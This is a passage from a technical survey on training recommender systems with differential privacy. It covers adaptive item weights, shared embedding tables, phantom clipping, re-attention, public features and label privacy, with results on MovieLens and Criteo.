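A user's total contribution then has length at most C·√β. Ordinary user-level clipping also limits this length, but it shrinks all of a user's gradients by the same factor. The weights change how the user's influence is divided among items.

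The published pseudocode clips the sum of the gradients from all of an item's raters instead of clipping each gradient. This protects users only under the accompanying proof's assumption that no single gradient is longer than C. Clipping each gradient in step 1 makes this assumption unnecessary.

To choose the weights, Krichene and colleagues minimize a bound on the training loss. Let nⱼ be the number of users who rated item j. The bound grows with

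Σⱼ 1/(ωⱼ² · nⱼ^γ),

where γ is 0 for general convex losses and 1 for strongly convex ones, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Raising ωⱼ uses budget from all nⱼ raters, so the average budget used per user is proportional to Σⱼ nⱼ·ωⱼ². Minimizing the bound with this average held fixed gives

ωⱼ ∝ 1/nⱼ^((1+γ)/4).

The weight is therefore proportional to nⱼ^(−1/4) for general convex losses and nⱼ^(−1/2) for strongly convex ones. Popular items get less weight because extra weight on them uses the budgets of more people and, in the strongly convex case, lowers the loss by less.

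The rule keeps only the average user within budget, so a final step scales down all of a user's weights if their squares add up to more than β. Krichene and colleagues point out that this step uses only the user's own ratings and the published item weights, so it can run separately for each user, like gradient clipping. When the true counts are private, the rule uses noisy counts. In the experiments, counting used 12% of the privacy budget at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 20.

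Weighting doesn't necessarily bias an item's vector. If all raters of a film have the same weight, the film's loss is multiplied by a constant, and its best vector stays the same. The final step introduces some bias when it scales down heavy users, because the film's vector then reflects lighter users' tastes more. In a neural click model, upweighting rare values would also change what the shared layers learn. The analysis doesn't cover that case, since it assumes separate parameters for each item.

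### One user with a hit and an obscure film

Suppose β is 1 and a user has rated two films, one with 25,600 ratings and one with 100. The table shows the user's weights for the two films under four rules. It also shows each film's signal-to-noise ratio, assuming that all its raters give it the same weight and that the noise in its row equals the signal from 30 ratings at full weight, which was the earlier break-even point at ε = 1.

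| Rule | Weight of the hit | Weight of the obscure film | Signal-to-noise, hit | Signal-to-noise, obscure film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.71 | 0.71 | 603 | 2.4 |
| nⱼ^(−1/4) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 207 | 3.2 |
| nⱼ^(−1/2) | 0.06 | 0.998 | 53 | 3.3 |
| 1/nⱼ | 0.004 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With an exponent of 1/4, the hit loses two thirds of its signal, but its row is still accurate to within a third of a degree. The last rule shifts too much of the budget to rare items, because it gives every item the same total signal regardless of how many people rated it.

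The obscure film gains little here because equal weights already give it half of the squared budget. It gains more from a more typical user, who has rated 49 such hits and one obscure film. Equal weighting gives each film a weight of 0.14. The exponent 1/4 raises the obscure film's weight to 0.50 and lowers each hit's only to 0.12. The exponent 1/2 gives the obscure film 0.92 and each hit 0.06. If all 100 of the obscure film's raters had similar histories, its signal-to-noise ratio would rise from about 0.5 to 1.7 with the exponent 1/4, or to 3.1 with 1/2.

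This shift also weakens the privacy of ratings of rare items, which the user-level guarantee does not show. With equal weights, a user-level budget of ε = 1 protects each of the 50 ratings with an ε of roughly 0.14, because each contributes only about a seventh of the user's total influence. With the exponent 1/2, the obscure rating would have an ε of roughly 0.9. The user-level guarantee stays the same, but the rating that may reveal the most about the user loses most of its extra protection.

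### The gain in theory

For DP-SGD on a general convex loss, the adaptive weights bring the expected excess loss, compared with the best non-private solution, down to at most about

R · C · √(m·d/(n·β)) · Σⱼ √nⱼ.

Here m is the number of items, n the number of users, d the number of coordinates per row, and R the diameter of the region searched during training. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. With equal weights, √(m·Σⱼ nⱼ) replaces Σⱼ √nⱼ. The two are equal if all items have the same number of ratings, and otherwise the adaptive bound is lower.

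For a rough idea of the gain on MovieLens 10M, suppose 20% of the films share 85% of the ratings equally, and the other films share the rest equally. The adaptive bound is then 1.3 times lower. For strongly convex losses, the bound becomes C²·d·m²/(n·λ·β), where λ is the minimum curvature, and it is 4.3 times lower under the same split. The real ratings are also uneven within each group, which makes both factors larger.

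These factors compare upper bounds, not measured errors. The proof also assumes that each item's raters are a random sample of users, but in practice fans of obscure films differ from other users. It covers only the training of item vectors with the user vectors held fixed, so it omits the error that noisy item vectors add to the user vectors.

Noisy counts weaken the bound further. In the strongly convex case, Krichene and colleagues analyse a variant based on least squares. If every count is accurate to within s, the variant's bound grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2s·(average of 1/nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of ratings for item j. With s = 10, this limit is 1.2 if every item has 100 ratings and 5 if every item has only five ratings.

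### Results on MovieLens

Krichene and colleagues tested exponents from 0 to 1 with both DPALS and DP-SGD. Unlike the usual form, their DP-SGD updates only the film vectors, uses the full dataset at each step, and alternates these updates with exact solutions for the user vectors. Adaptive weights improved both methods on both MovieLens benchmarks, even over a baseline that kept each user's rarest ratings. The gain was especially large on MovieLens 20M at every ε tested.

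The best exponents were usually between 1/4 and 1/2, as the theory predicts. DP-SGD was more sensitive to the exponent and did best at 1/4. An exponent of 1 clearly reduced overall accuracy.

Adaptive weights do not make up for an unsuitable training method. *Private Learning with Public Features* uses the exponent 1/4 throughout, yet training all the parameters together with plain DP-SGD gave a Recall@20 of only 0.206 on MovieLens 20M at ε = 20. DPALS had reached 0.312 at ε = 1 without adaptive weights.

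To see which films gained, Krichene and colleagues sorted them by number of ratings and divided them into five equal groups. On MovieLens 10M at ε = 1, adaptive weights lowered the RMSE of DPALS by at least 21.6% for the rarest fifth of films, 23.7% for the next rarest, 22.8% for the second most popular and 8.4% for the most popular. The gaps narrowed as ε grew.

So popular films did not lose accuracy overall in this test, although they received a smaller share of the budget. Less noise in the vectors of rarer films probably improved the user vectors, which helped popular films too. But larger exponents generally improved accuracy for the two rarest groups and reduced it for the most popular one. A service that mainly recommends hits might prefer an exponent near 1/4, while a service that wants people to explore its catalogue could accept a higher one.

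The gains for the rarest films are hard to interpret. "Private Learning with Public Features" describes the MovieLens 10M benchmark as using all the films, so the comparison model probably gave rare films very noisy vectors. The 21.6% lower error could mean only that the predictions became less erratic, without the model learning who likes these films. Comparing the model's predictions with each user's average rating would distinguish the two explanations, but Krichene and colleagues don't report that comparison by popularity group.

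On MovieLens 20M at ε = 1, the films that the models placed closest to *The Shawshank Redemption*, which has 47,518 ratings, were much the same with and without privacy. For *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, a Japanese animated film with 2,151 ratings, DPALS listed one related film followed by *The Terminal*, *Finding Neverland* and *The Ring*. With adaptive weights, all six neighbours were Japanese animated films. For *Interstellar*, with 1,048 ratings, both private models still gave mixed results.

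None of the films in these examples is really rare. The average film in this dataset has about 500 ratings, and even *Interstellar* has twice that many.

### Films with only a handful of ratings

Weighting can't give an item more signal than its raters' combined privacy budgets allow. Even if every rater of a film spent their entire budget on it, the film would need about 30 raters for its signal to match the noise at ε = 1. The earlier worst-case lower bound gave a similar figure, so a better weighting rule would not remove this limit.

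The films that benefit most have somewhat more ratings. If each user divides the budget equally among 50 films, a film needs about 30 × √50 ≈ 210 raters to match the noise. Shifting the budget can lower this number to 30 at best, so films with between 30 and 210 raters could gain the most.

These gains depend on raters having also rated more popular films, whose share of the budget can go to the rare ones. If someone has rated 50 equally obscure films, each still gets a weight of 0.14. The correlation that Chien and colleagues found suggests that rare films depend heavily on people with long histories, whose budgets have to cover many films. Users with niche tastes may therefore contribute less to the films they care about than the example with 49 hits implies.

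At strict privacy budgets, it is also hard to tell which films are rare. In the DPALS experiments at ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 100, so a film with five ratings appears more popular than one with 100 about a quarter of the time. A larger ε would make the counts more accurate and lower the break-even point, but this may not be enough for the rarest items.

When a film has three ratings, most of a private model's information about it has to come from other sources. *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (Curmei, Krichene and colleagues, 2023) attributes the remaining accuracy loss to noisy item vectors, particularly those of rare items, and proposes supplementing the ratings with public information such as a film's director.

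## Model designs that tolerate the noise

The same privacy noise damages some models far more than others. Using one embedding table for both input and output roughly doubled NDCG@10 at ε = 5 in the private transformer that Ding and colleagues trained on MovieLens-1M. Making a model smaller also reduces the total noise, but rare items benefit less than would be expected from the drop in total noise.

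### Shorter vectors

By the earlier rule of thumb, a row's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. At ε = 1, if every mention contributes the full clipping norm, an item needs about 30 mentions for its signal to match the noise when its row has 64 coordinates, about 15 when it has 16, and about 10 when it has 8.

Reducing the number of dimensions, d, improves predictions less than this suggests. If the user's vector is accurate and has a fixed norm, only the noise along that vector affects a dot product, and the amount of that noise is the same at any d. Reducing d helps more when the user's vector is noisy too, because the dot product of two noise vectors typically grows with √d. However, vectors with fewer dimensions have less room to represent differences in taste.

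Measurements of how vector length affects private models are mixed. Mugdho and Imtiaz (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization for Recommendation Systems using Gaussian Mechanism*, found that longer vectors brought the non-private error close to zero, while the private models fell further behind. An error near zero suggests that they measured it on the training ratings, so the result is weak evidence of which length is best for new predictions. In *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021), a private recommender still became more accurate with longer vectors, but it adds noise to the training objective, not to the gradients as DP-SGD does.

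*Sharper Utility Bounds for Differentially Private Models* (2022) tried to isolate the effect of model size by padding three tabular datasets with features that were always zero. At ε = 0.5, accuracy generally fell as the number of features grew. A weight on a feature that is always zero can't affect a prediction, so the drop may come from a step that links the weights, such as rescaling a noisy gradient by its total length.

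### Hashed vocabularies and shared codes

Another way to shrink a table is to have several items share each row. As Ghazi and colleagues note, software commonly hashes text categories into a fixed number of buckets. Hashing a million films into 100,000 buckets leaves a tenth as many noisy parameters. But if the ten films in a bucket have unrelated audiences, a film with three mentions gains no signal about its own audience from sharing a row. The row receives as much noise as before, and updates from the other nine films move it in unrelated directions. If the model has no other information about the films, it also gives all ten the same score.

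Sharing works better between similar items. Semantic IDs replace an item's arbitrary number with a short sequence of codes computed from its content, so similar items share codes. *HASTE* (2026) uses four codes per item. With 256 possible codes in each position, 1,024 code vectors can represent a million items. If a million examples each mention one item, an average code vector gets about 3,900 mentions, compared with one for an average item. Under the rule of thumb, the code vector's signal-to-noise ratio at ε = 1 could reach about 65 if all the items sharing the code push its vector in the same direction.

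*IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta use semantic IDs as inputs to ranking models, with better results for new items and more stable embeddings. Those results were obtained without privacy noise. Semantic IDs also lose information. Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, tested eight ways of constructing them on three Amazon product categories. On average, an item's neighbours by semantic ID included only 32.2% of its ten nearest neighbours in the original content vectors. That loss might be acceptable in a private model in exchange for less noise, but the semantic IDs must not leak private data.

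### Low-rank updates

A low-rank method trains two thin matrices, L and R, whose product approximates a large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Ito, Liew and colleagues (2022) combined this with sparsity in *Scaling Private Deep Learning with Low-Rank and Sparse Gradients*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Score each input and output of a layer by the total absolute size of its weights.
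2. Approximate the weight matrix by the product LR.
3. Compute each example's gradients for L and R, and set them to zero for the inputs and outputs with the lowest scores.
4. Clip the remaining gradients, add noise to them, and convert the result into an update of the full matrix.

The first two steps use no privacy budget because the current weights are already private. When Ito and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews at ε = 3.3, they measured these accuracies:

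| Share frozen | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 81.0% |
| Half | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 80.3% |

Freezing half of the weights did not help on its own, but it added two to four percentage points to the low-rank versions. The gains were larger for an image classifier trained from scratch, whose accuracy at ε = 0.8 rose from 23.2% with ordinary DP-SGD to 42.2%. Some of that gain comes from better training settings, because ordinary DP-SGD ran out of memory with large batches and so used batches of 350 instead of 1,000 and half as many passes over the data.

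These experiments applied the method to ordinary layers, not embedding tables. Ghazi and colleagues explain why tables benefit less. For a table with m rows and d columns, rank r reduces the number of trained values by a factor of

m·d / ((m + d)·r),

which is always less than d/r. Rank 8 shrinks the square layer above by a factor of 62.5, but a table of a million rows with 64 columns by a factor of only 8. Each item also keeps r numbers of its own. The low-rank table is equivalent to a table of 8-number vectors followed by a small matrix that all items share, so a film with three mentions still has to learn its own vector from three mentions.

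Ghazi and colleagues compared the low-rank method LoRA with DP-AdaFEST on RoBERTa's word vectors at ε = 1. When they allowed an accuracy loss of 0.001 relative to DP-SGD, LoRA made the gradient about 6 times smaller and DP-AdaFEST made it about 15 times smaller. At a loss of 0.01, the factors were 47 for LoRA and 54 for DP-AdaFEST.

Low-rank corrections may still suit recommenders that already have a good table. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) got strong results by adding rank-2 matrices to the full item table of a federated recommender. *Towards Efficient Communication and Secure Federated Recommendation System via Low-rank Training* (2024) uses low-rank item updates mainly to reduce the data phones send. Neither result shows how much accuracy low-rank updates would preserve under DP-SGD.

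### One table for inputs and outputs

A transformer recommender looks up the vectors of the films in a user's history, then scores each candidate film by the dot product of its vector with the network's output. Ding and colleagues compared a model that uses one table of film vectors for both steps with a model that uses a separate table for each. At ε = 5 on MovieLens-1M, sharing one table raised NDCG@10 from 0.0233 to 0.0457.

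The shared 64-column table also did better than two 32-column tables, which have the same number of parameters, so the reduction in parameters does not explain this gain.

Sharing also gives each row more signal. A film's row receives gradient both when the film appears in a history and when the model has to predict it, but it receives noise only once per step. If the two gradients are equally long and point the same way, the row's signal doubles before clipping. Clipping can reduce this gain, to a factor of √2 if nearly all of an example's gradient is in the embedding tables.

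Sharing helped even more at ε = 10, raising the score from 0.0274 to 0.0799, so less noise is probably not the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues argue that with separate tables, the model has to learn from noisy gradients that a film in the history and the same film among the candidates are related. They did not compare the two designs without privacy, so it is unclear how much sharing would help an ordinary model.

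### Phantom clipping

Sharing makes clipping harder. Ghost clipping assumes that the model uses each layer only once. With a shared table, the two uses contribute to the same rows. If g_in is the gradient from the lookups and g_out the gradient from scoring the candidates, the squared length of their sum is

‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2⟨g_in, g_out⟩.

The last term is the overlap. Suppose each film's vector is a single number, the lookups give three films the gradients (0, 3, 0), and the scoring gives them (2, 1, −2). The sum is (2, 4, −2), and its squared length is 24, made up of the three terms 9, 9 and 6. Leaving out the overlap would give 18, so the computed length would be too small and the gradient could still exceed the clipping norm after clipping.

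Phantom clipping, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, computes the three terms as follows:

1. Compare every pair of positions in the user's history. Whenever both hold the same film, add the dot product of their lookup gradients. The total is ‖g_in‖².
2. Add up the squares of all entries of g_out to get ‖g_out‖².
3. For each position in the history, take that film's row of g_out and compute its dot product with the lookup gradient at that position. Add these up and double the result.

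The published pseudocode squares the first term again, but this does not follow from the algebra. Code that follows the pseudocode literally would underestimate the length whenever that term is below 1, and the noise might then be too weak for the claimed ε.

Phantom clipping gives the same gradient lengths as computing every gradient in full, so it does not affect accuracy directly. But it saves enough memory to allow large batches, and the best settings for the transformer always combined a large batch with a high learning rate. On a 16 GB graphics card, phantom clipping allowed batches up to 450 times larger than standard ghost clipping did, and trained up to 100 times faster. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a version of ghost clipping adapted to embedding lookups could save as much memory, although it would not support embedding sharing.

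It is less clear how well the method scales to large catalogues. As written, it takes g_out, a gradient with one row per item, as an input for every example. For a million items with 64 numbers each, g_out takes up 256 MB per example, unless the software also avoids storing it.

### Why noisy items attract too much attention

Attention determines how much each film in a history contributes to the prediction. The transformer computes a score xᵢ = q·kᵢ for film i, where the key kᵢ comes from the film's embedding row and the query q describes what the model is looking for. The film's attention weight is

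exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Noise in the embedding row adds an error z to the score. Even if z is zero on average, it raises the average of the exponential, because an error of +1 multiplies exp(x) by 2.72, while an error of −1 multiplies it by 0.37, and the average of these two factors is 1.54. For Gaussian noise with variance v, the average of exp(z) is the integral of

exp(z) · exp(−z²/(2v)) / √(2πv).

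The exponents add up to v/2 − (z − v)²/(2v). The exponential of the second term, multiplied by 1/√(2πv), is a Gaussian curve centred on v, which integrates to 1. This leaves exp(v/2), the factor by which noise multiplies the exponential on average.

The effect of noise on a film's attention depends on the other films in the history. The table shows the effect on one noisy film in a history of 100 equally relevant films when the other 99 have no noise.

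| Variance of the noise in the score | Factor exp(v/2) | Average attention on the noisy film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 4.4% |

The attention grows by less than the factor because the film's own exponential is also in the denominator's sum. With only two equally relevant films, its average attention would stay at exactly 50%. Ding and colleagues therefore derive the effect for items that should receive little attention, which describes most items in a long history. The rare items among them have the noisiest rows.

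### The re-attention correction

Re-attention estimates the variance for each film and divides out the extra factor:

1. Set each embedding row's initial noise level to its effective error, which is larger for rarer films.
2. Carry the noise estimates through the layers. For a product of an independent input and weight with means μₓ and μ_w and variances σₓ² and σ_w², the variance is σₓ²σ_w² + σₓ²μ_w² + σ_w²μₓ². A similar formula covers the activation functions.
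3. Divide film i's attention weight by exp(‖q‖²σᵢ²/2), where σᵢ² is the estimated variance of each coordinate of its key.

The correction changes only how the model processes each example, so clipping still limits one user's influence. But the effective error depends on how often each film occurs. Ding and colleagues assume these frequencies are public or already private, and do not count estimating them against the privacy budget.

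The method is better understood as a discount on films with unreliable vectors than as a correction of their errors, because dividing by an average factor can't undo the error in a particular row. If noise lowers a rare film's score, the method lowers the film's weight even further. The discount is also approximate because the effective error describes the noise of a single step, not the noise that a row has accumulated since training began.

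### Results on MovieLens and Amazon

Ding and colleagues tested small transformers with two blocks and 64-dimensional vectors on MovieLens-1M and Amazon game reviews. The GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks with a shared table. All scores are NDCG@10 on the full catalogue, with user-level privacy.

| | MovieLens, ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 | Amazon, ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
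| GRU | 0.0226 | 0.0240 | 0.0281 | 0.0113 | 0.0133 | 0.0147 |
| LSTM | 0.0265 | 0.0276 | 0.0295 | 0.0119 | 0.0123 | 0.0134 |
| Transformer, separate tables | 0.0233 | 0.0256 | 0.0274 | 0.0116 | 0.0120 | 0.0140 |
| Transformer, shared table | 0.0457 | 0.0705 | 0.0799 | 0.0137 | 0.0154 | 0.0157 |
| With re-attention | 0.0588 | 0.0770 | 0.0842 | 0.0164 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 |

On MovieLens, sharing the embedding table matters more than re-attention at every privacy budget. But a shared table alone is not enough, since the recurrent networks have one and still score about as low as the transformer with separate tables.

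Re-attention improved the MovieLens score by 29% at ε = 5 and by 5% at ε = 10, which fits the theory that stronger noise distorts attention more. But on Amazon, the gain was smaller at ε = 5 (20%) than at ε = 10 (27%). Ding and colleagues suspect that the data was too sparse and the noise too strong at ε = 5. Re-attention also made training more stable, especially on Amazon, where the ordinary transformer's accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs.

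Re-attention at ε = 5 closes about a fifth of the gap between the shared-table transformer and non-private SASRec, whose score of 0.108 is the rough baseline used earlier.

On Amazon, even at ε = 10, the best model placed the right product in its top ten for only 3.7% of users, compared with 15.4% on MovieLens. Ding and colleagues report no Amazon results for a non-private model or a popularity list, so we can't tell how much of the low Amazon score is due to privacy and how much to sparse data.

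Each of these figures is the best result from 25 combinations of batch size and learning rate, and ε does not include the privacy loss from choosing the best combination.

### Do larger neural models absorb the noise?

Parsarad and Wagner's comparison can't show that high capacity helps a model tolerate noise. Their NCF model was robust but tiny, and their VAE, also a neural network, was the most sensitive of the four models.

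The models differed in training objective and training length as well as size. BPR and NCF learned to separate chosen items from others, but SVD learned to predict ratings, even though the test measured ranking. With DP-SGD, NCF stopped after an average of 18 epochs on MovieLens and eight on Yelp, compared with 400 for SVD and BPR. A shorter run can use less noise per step at the same ε, so the models did not train under the same conditions.

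Models without deep networks can differ just as much in how well they tolerate noise. *Differentially Private Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2017) compared matrix factorization with a neighbourhood model, which predicts ratings from those of similar items or users. Matrix factorization lost accuracy quickly below ε = 20, while the neighbourhood model stayed accurate down to about ε = 1 and did best with relatively few neighbours.

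For language models, *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that DP-SGD worked best on small models and reduced accuracy on large ones. Overall, the evidence favours particular designs over size alone. A fair test of size would vary only the width of one recommender, tune each version separately, and rank the full catalogue.

### Generative and language-model recommenders

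Generative recommenders predict the next item by generating its semantic ID one code at a time. They could suit private training because they don't need a separate vector for every item, but little or no published work seems to train them with DP-SGD. Errors might also build up across the codes, since a wrong first code rules out the right item. Wang and Li found that even without privacy noise, the generative recommender TIGER kept only 29.9% of the correct items that had been plausible recommendations before it generated the codes.

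*Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026) adds Gaussian noise directly to item embeddings, whereas DP-SGD adds it to gradients. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the cosine similarity between the original and noisy vectors from 0.82–0.91 to 0.33–0.41. Lower similarity makes the original vectors harder to recover, but it does not guarantee differential privacy.

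Private fine-tuning of language models for other tasks is more developed. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), LoRA with rank 8 cut the number of parameters that receive noise by a factor of about 100. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also raised LoRA's scaling factor from 32 to 512 to strengthen the trained update without adding noise to the gradients. But the scaling factor also multiplies the noise accumulated in the trained matrices, so raising it probably works much like raising the learning rate.

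A company could also train the recommender on synthetic data, without DP-SGD. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2024 method that trains a language model privately and uses it to write synthetic search queries for training a retrieval system. The retrieval system can train on those queries as often as needed without using more of the privacy budget, but it can learn only the patterns preserved in the synthetic text.

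## Using public or less sensitive features

Only what a model computes from private data needs privacy noise. A film's director doesn't depend on who watches the film, so a recommender can use that fact without adding noise or using any of its privacy budget. This helps most with rare films, because a private model can learn very little from their few ratings. Other methods leave part of each training record unprotected, such as the page on which an advertisement appeared. They can lose less accuracy at the same ε, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the unprotected part.

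### Features that act like extra raters

DPALS, the private version of alternating least squares, computes each film's vector from noisy sums over its raters. Curmei and colleagues add exact sums over the film's public features. Their method, DP-CMF, factorizes the rating matrix together with a second matrix that lists each film's features, and uses the same film vectors for both. An actor then works like an extra user who has "rated" all of their own films, and whose ratings need no protection. Each round has five steps:

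1. Every user computes their own vector from the current film vectors and their own ratings, as in DPALS.
2. The server computes a vector fₖ for each feature k in the same way, from the vectors of the films that have it.
3. For every film j, the server computes the noisy matrix Hⱼ and the noisy vector wⱼ from the film's raters, as in DPALS.
4. It computes the same quantities from the film's features, without noise: H′ⱼ = λ′I + Σₖ fₖfₖᵀ and w′ⱼ = Σₖ sₖⱼfₖ, where sₖⱼ is the entry for feature k and film j.
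5. The new film vector is vⱼ = (Hⱼ + αH′ⱼ)⁻¹(wⱼ + αw′ⱼ).

The constant α sets how much weight the features get. Steps 2 and 4 use only public data and film vectors that are already differentially private, so adding the features doesn't change ε.

In the earlier example of a film with 40 raters, each vector is a single number, the correct value is 2, H is 10, w is 20, and the noise in both H and w has a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the features alone give an estimate of 1.5, with αH′ = 100 and αw′ = 150.

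| Noise in H and w | Vector from ratings only | Vector from ratings and features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.55 |
| +20 and −20 | 0 | 1.15 |
| −20 and +20 | 0, after the correction for negative values | 1.90 |

The features pull the model's estimate for a film towards its estimates for similar films. This introduces bias but makes the estimate much less sensitive to the noise. The tradeoff is more worthwhile when privacy is stricter, so at small ε the recommendations depend more on the film's features and less on who rated it.

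### Gains on MovieLens 10M

Curmei and colleagues compared DP-CMF with DPALS at ε between 1 and 20, giving extra weight to rare films in both. They tried three sources of public information:

- 12,637 genres, topics and people from Wikidata
- similarity scores between films, from a non-private model trained on MovieLens 20M
- the ratings of up to 70,152 MovieLens 20M users, whom they treated as public

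All three reduced the rating error, and combining them reduced it further. Public information closed up to 60% of the gap between private and non-private training. The gap was widest at small ε.

Public ratings gave the lowest overall error. Ratings from even 1,000 public users helped about as much as all the Wikidata features. Curmei and colleagues also divided the films into four equal groups by popularity. At ε = 1, public ratings worked best for the most popular group, while Wikidata features worked best for the other three. About 90% of the public ratings were for films in the most popular group, compared with 37% of the Wikidata entries. Ratings of popular films can improve predictions for a rare film only if something connects the films, such as a shared actor, and cast information alone produced most of the gain from Wikidata.

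Curmei and colleagues removed from the public ratings anyone who was also in MovieLens 10M, but they don't mention doing the same for the model that produced the similarity scores. If that model was trained on data from the same people, the scores contain private information that the stated ε doesn't cover.

### Building item vectors from features

DP-CMF learns a separate vector for each film. *Private Learning with Public Features* instead trains a small network that computes the vector from the film's features. The network looks up a vector for each of the film's genres, people and roles, averages the vectors within each category, and passes the averages through a final layer. A rating of a popular film therefore also trains the vectors of its actors, which the network reuses for obscure films with the same actors.

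Training this network with DP-SGD would add noise to the vector of every feature. In MovieLens 10M there are 58,619 features for only 10,677 films. The paper avoids this by splitting the gradient into a public and a private part. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

Σⱼ Jⱼ · (Hⱼvⱼ − wⱼ).

Jⱼ describes how film j's vector changes with θ, and it depends only on public features and the current parameters. Only Hⱼ and wⱼ depend on the ratings, and they are the same sums as in DPALS. The algorithm adds noise to these sums once and can then take any number of gradient steps without adding more. The gradients also stay sparse.

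For linear networks, the paper proves an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of items, while the usual bound for noisy gradient descent grows with the square root of the number of features. By that comparison, the paper's bound is about 2.3 times lower for MovieLens 10M. The proof covers a variant that draws fresh noise at every step, but reusing the noise worked better in the experiments.

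On MovieLens 10M, the method's RMSE was 0.025 lower than DP-CMF's at ε = 1 and 0.012 lower at ε = 20. It also trained about 100 times faster than a version that used DP-SGD for the item network. On MovieLens 20M, the gain over DP-CMF was smaller, and public features improved the method but made the DP-SGD version worse. DP-SGD treats public features as private, so it adds noise to one more vector for each additional feature.

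The method works best with few items and many ratings per item, because each item needs its own noisy sums. If an advertising system treats font size as a feature, two ads that differ only in font size count as different items and split their data, so the paper recommends leaving out such details. It also describes an extension to other losses, which click models would need, but doesn't test it.

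Text is another source of public features, but it can undermine weaker forms of protection. Beková and Alves showed that outsiders can match item vectors made from film descriptions to the films' real titles. This is harmless in a public catalogue, but it matters if a company releases ratings with the film names replaced by numbers. Rewriting the descriptions without titles or names made the vectors much harder to match to titles, but worked less well against attackers who had their own plot descriptions. It also made rating predictions worse.

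### Label privacy and randomized response

The methods above treat the catalogue as public but still hide which films a person watched. An advertising company often already knows which ad a person saw and on what page, because it served the ad. It may not know whether the person later bought the product on another site. Label differential privacy protects only this outcome, which is the example's label. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one example's label, and the attacker may know all the features.

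The simplest way to make labels differentially private is randomized response, which keeps each yes-or-no label with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. Training can then use any optimizer and any number of passes, because the labels are already private. A browser can randomize the label before sending it, so users don't have to trust the company's server.

Rare outcomes make randomized response expensive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ads lead to a purchase:

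| ε | Real purchases still labelled as purchases | Non-purchases labelled as purchases | Estimated total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 2,662 | 100 ± 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 470 | 100 ± 23 |
| 5 | 99 | 66 | 100 ± 8 |

The last column gives the average estimate and its standard deviation. If a trusted server added noise to the total instead, the error at ε = 1 would be only one or two purchases.

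Training needs a similar correction. If L(y) is the loss for label y and ŷ is the noisy label, the corrected loss is

(p · L(ŷ) − (1 − p) · L(1 − ŷ)) / (2p − 1).

The corrected loss is unbiased because its average over the random flips equals the loss for the true label, but it is very noisy when ε is small.

### Noisy labels first, then DP-SGD

Many advertising records also contain sensitive features, for example whether the person had put the product in a shopping cart. Label privacy would expose these, while ordinary DP-SGD adds noise even for features the attacker already knows. Chua and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their hybrid method protects the sensitive features and the label, and works as follows:

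1. Split the privacy budget into ε₁ = min(0.6ε, 3) and ε₂ = ε − ε₁.
2. Randomize the labels with ε₁. Train on the known features with ordinary SGD, replacing the output of the layers for sensitive features with zeros.
3. Train the whole model with DP-SGD at ε₂, using all the features and the true labels.

Of a total privacy budget of ε = 3, the noisy labels use 1.8 and DP-SGD uses 1.2. DP-SGD then starts from a model already trained on the known features, so it mainly has to learn what the sensitive features add.

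The table shows the increase in AUC loss on the Criteo Attribution data, with user-level privacy and one example per user. The non-private model has an AUC of 0.841.

| ε | Randomized response | DP-SGD | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

At ε = 3, these losses correspond to AUCs of about 0.818, 0.827 and 0.835. Randomized response hardly improves above ε = 3 because it discards the sensitive features. The hybrid has the smallest loss in every row, but DP-SGD also protects the known features, so its guarantee covers more at the same ε.

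The hybrid did worse than DP-SGD alone on the Criteo click data at strict privacy. When DP-SGD made 64 passes over the data, the loss at ε = 1 rose by 12.9% with the hybrid and 9.7% with DP-SGD alone. At ε = 3, the hybrid again did better, with a rise of 6.4% compared with 7.9%. Setting ε₁ to zero turns the hybrid into DP-SGD, so a better split of the privacy budget could have kept it from doing worse at ε = 1.

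These gains also depend on which features count as sensitive. The meanings of the features in both public datasets are secret, so Chua and colleagues chose the sensitive ones arbitrarily, picking two of the nine unnamed categories in the attribution data and every second feature in the click data. If the sensitive features held most of the useful information, the first phase would help less.

### What advertisers can treat as known

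The CriteoPrivateAds dataset gives a more realistic division. Sebbar and colleagues sorted its features by what an advertising company could record and use under Chrome's proposed rules for ads without third-party cookies:

| Features | Approximate number | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The ad and its campaign | 10 | No limit on recording |
| The context in which the ad appears | 10 | No limit on recording |
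| The user's activity on a single site | 30 | Must fit into a 12-bit signal |
| The user's activity across advertisers | 10 | Must fit into the same signal; only the browser has them at prediction time |
| Other activity across sites | 80 | Not available for training |

The roughly 20 features that describe the ad and its context are the natural candidates for "known" features. Sebbar and colleagues report only non-private baselines, so it is unclear how much accuracy the hybrid would retain if the features were split this way.

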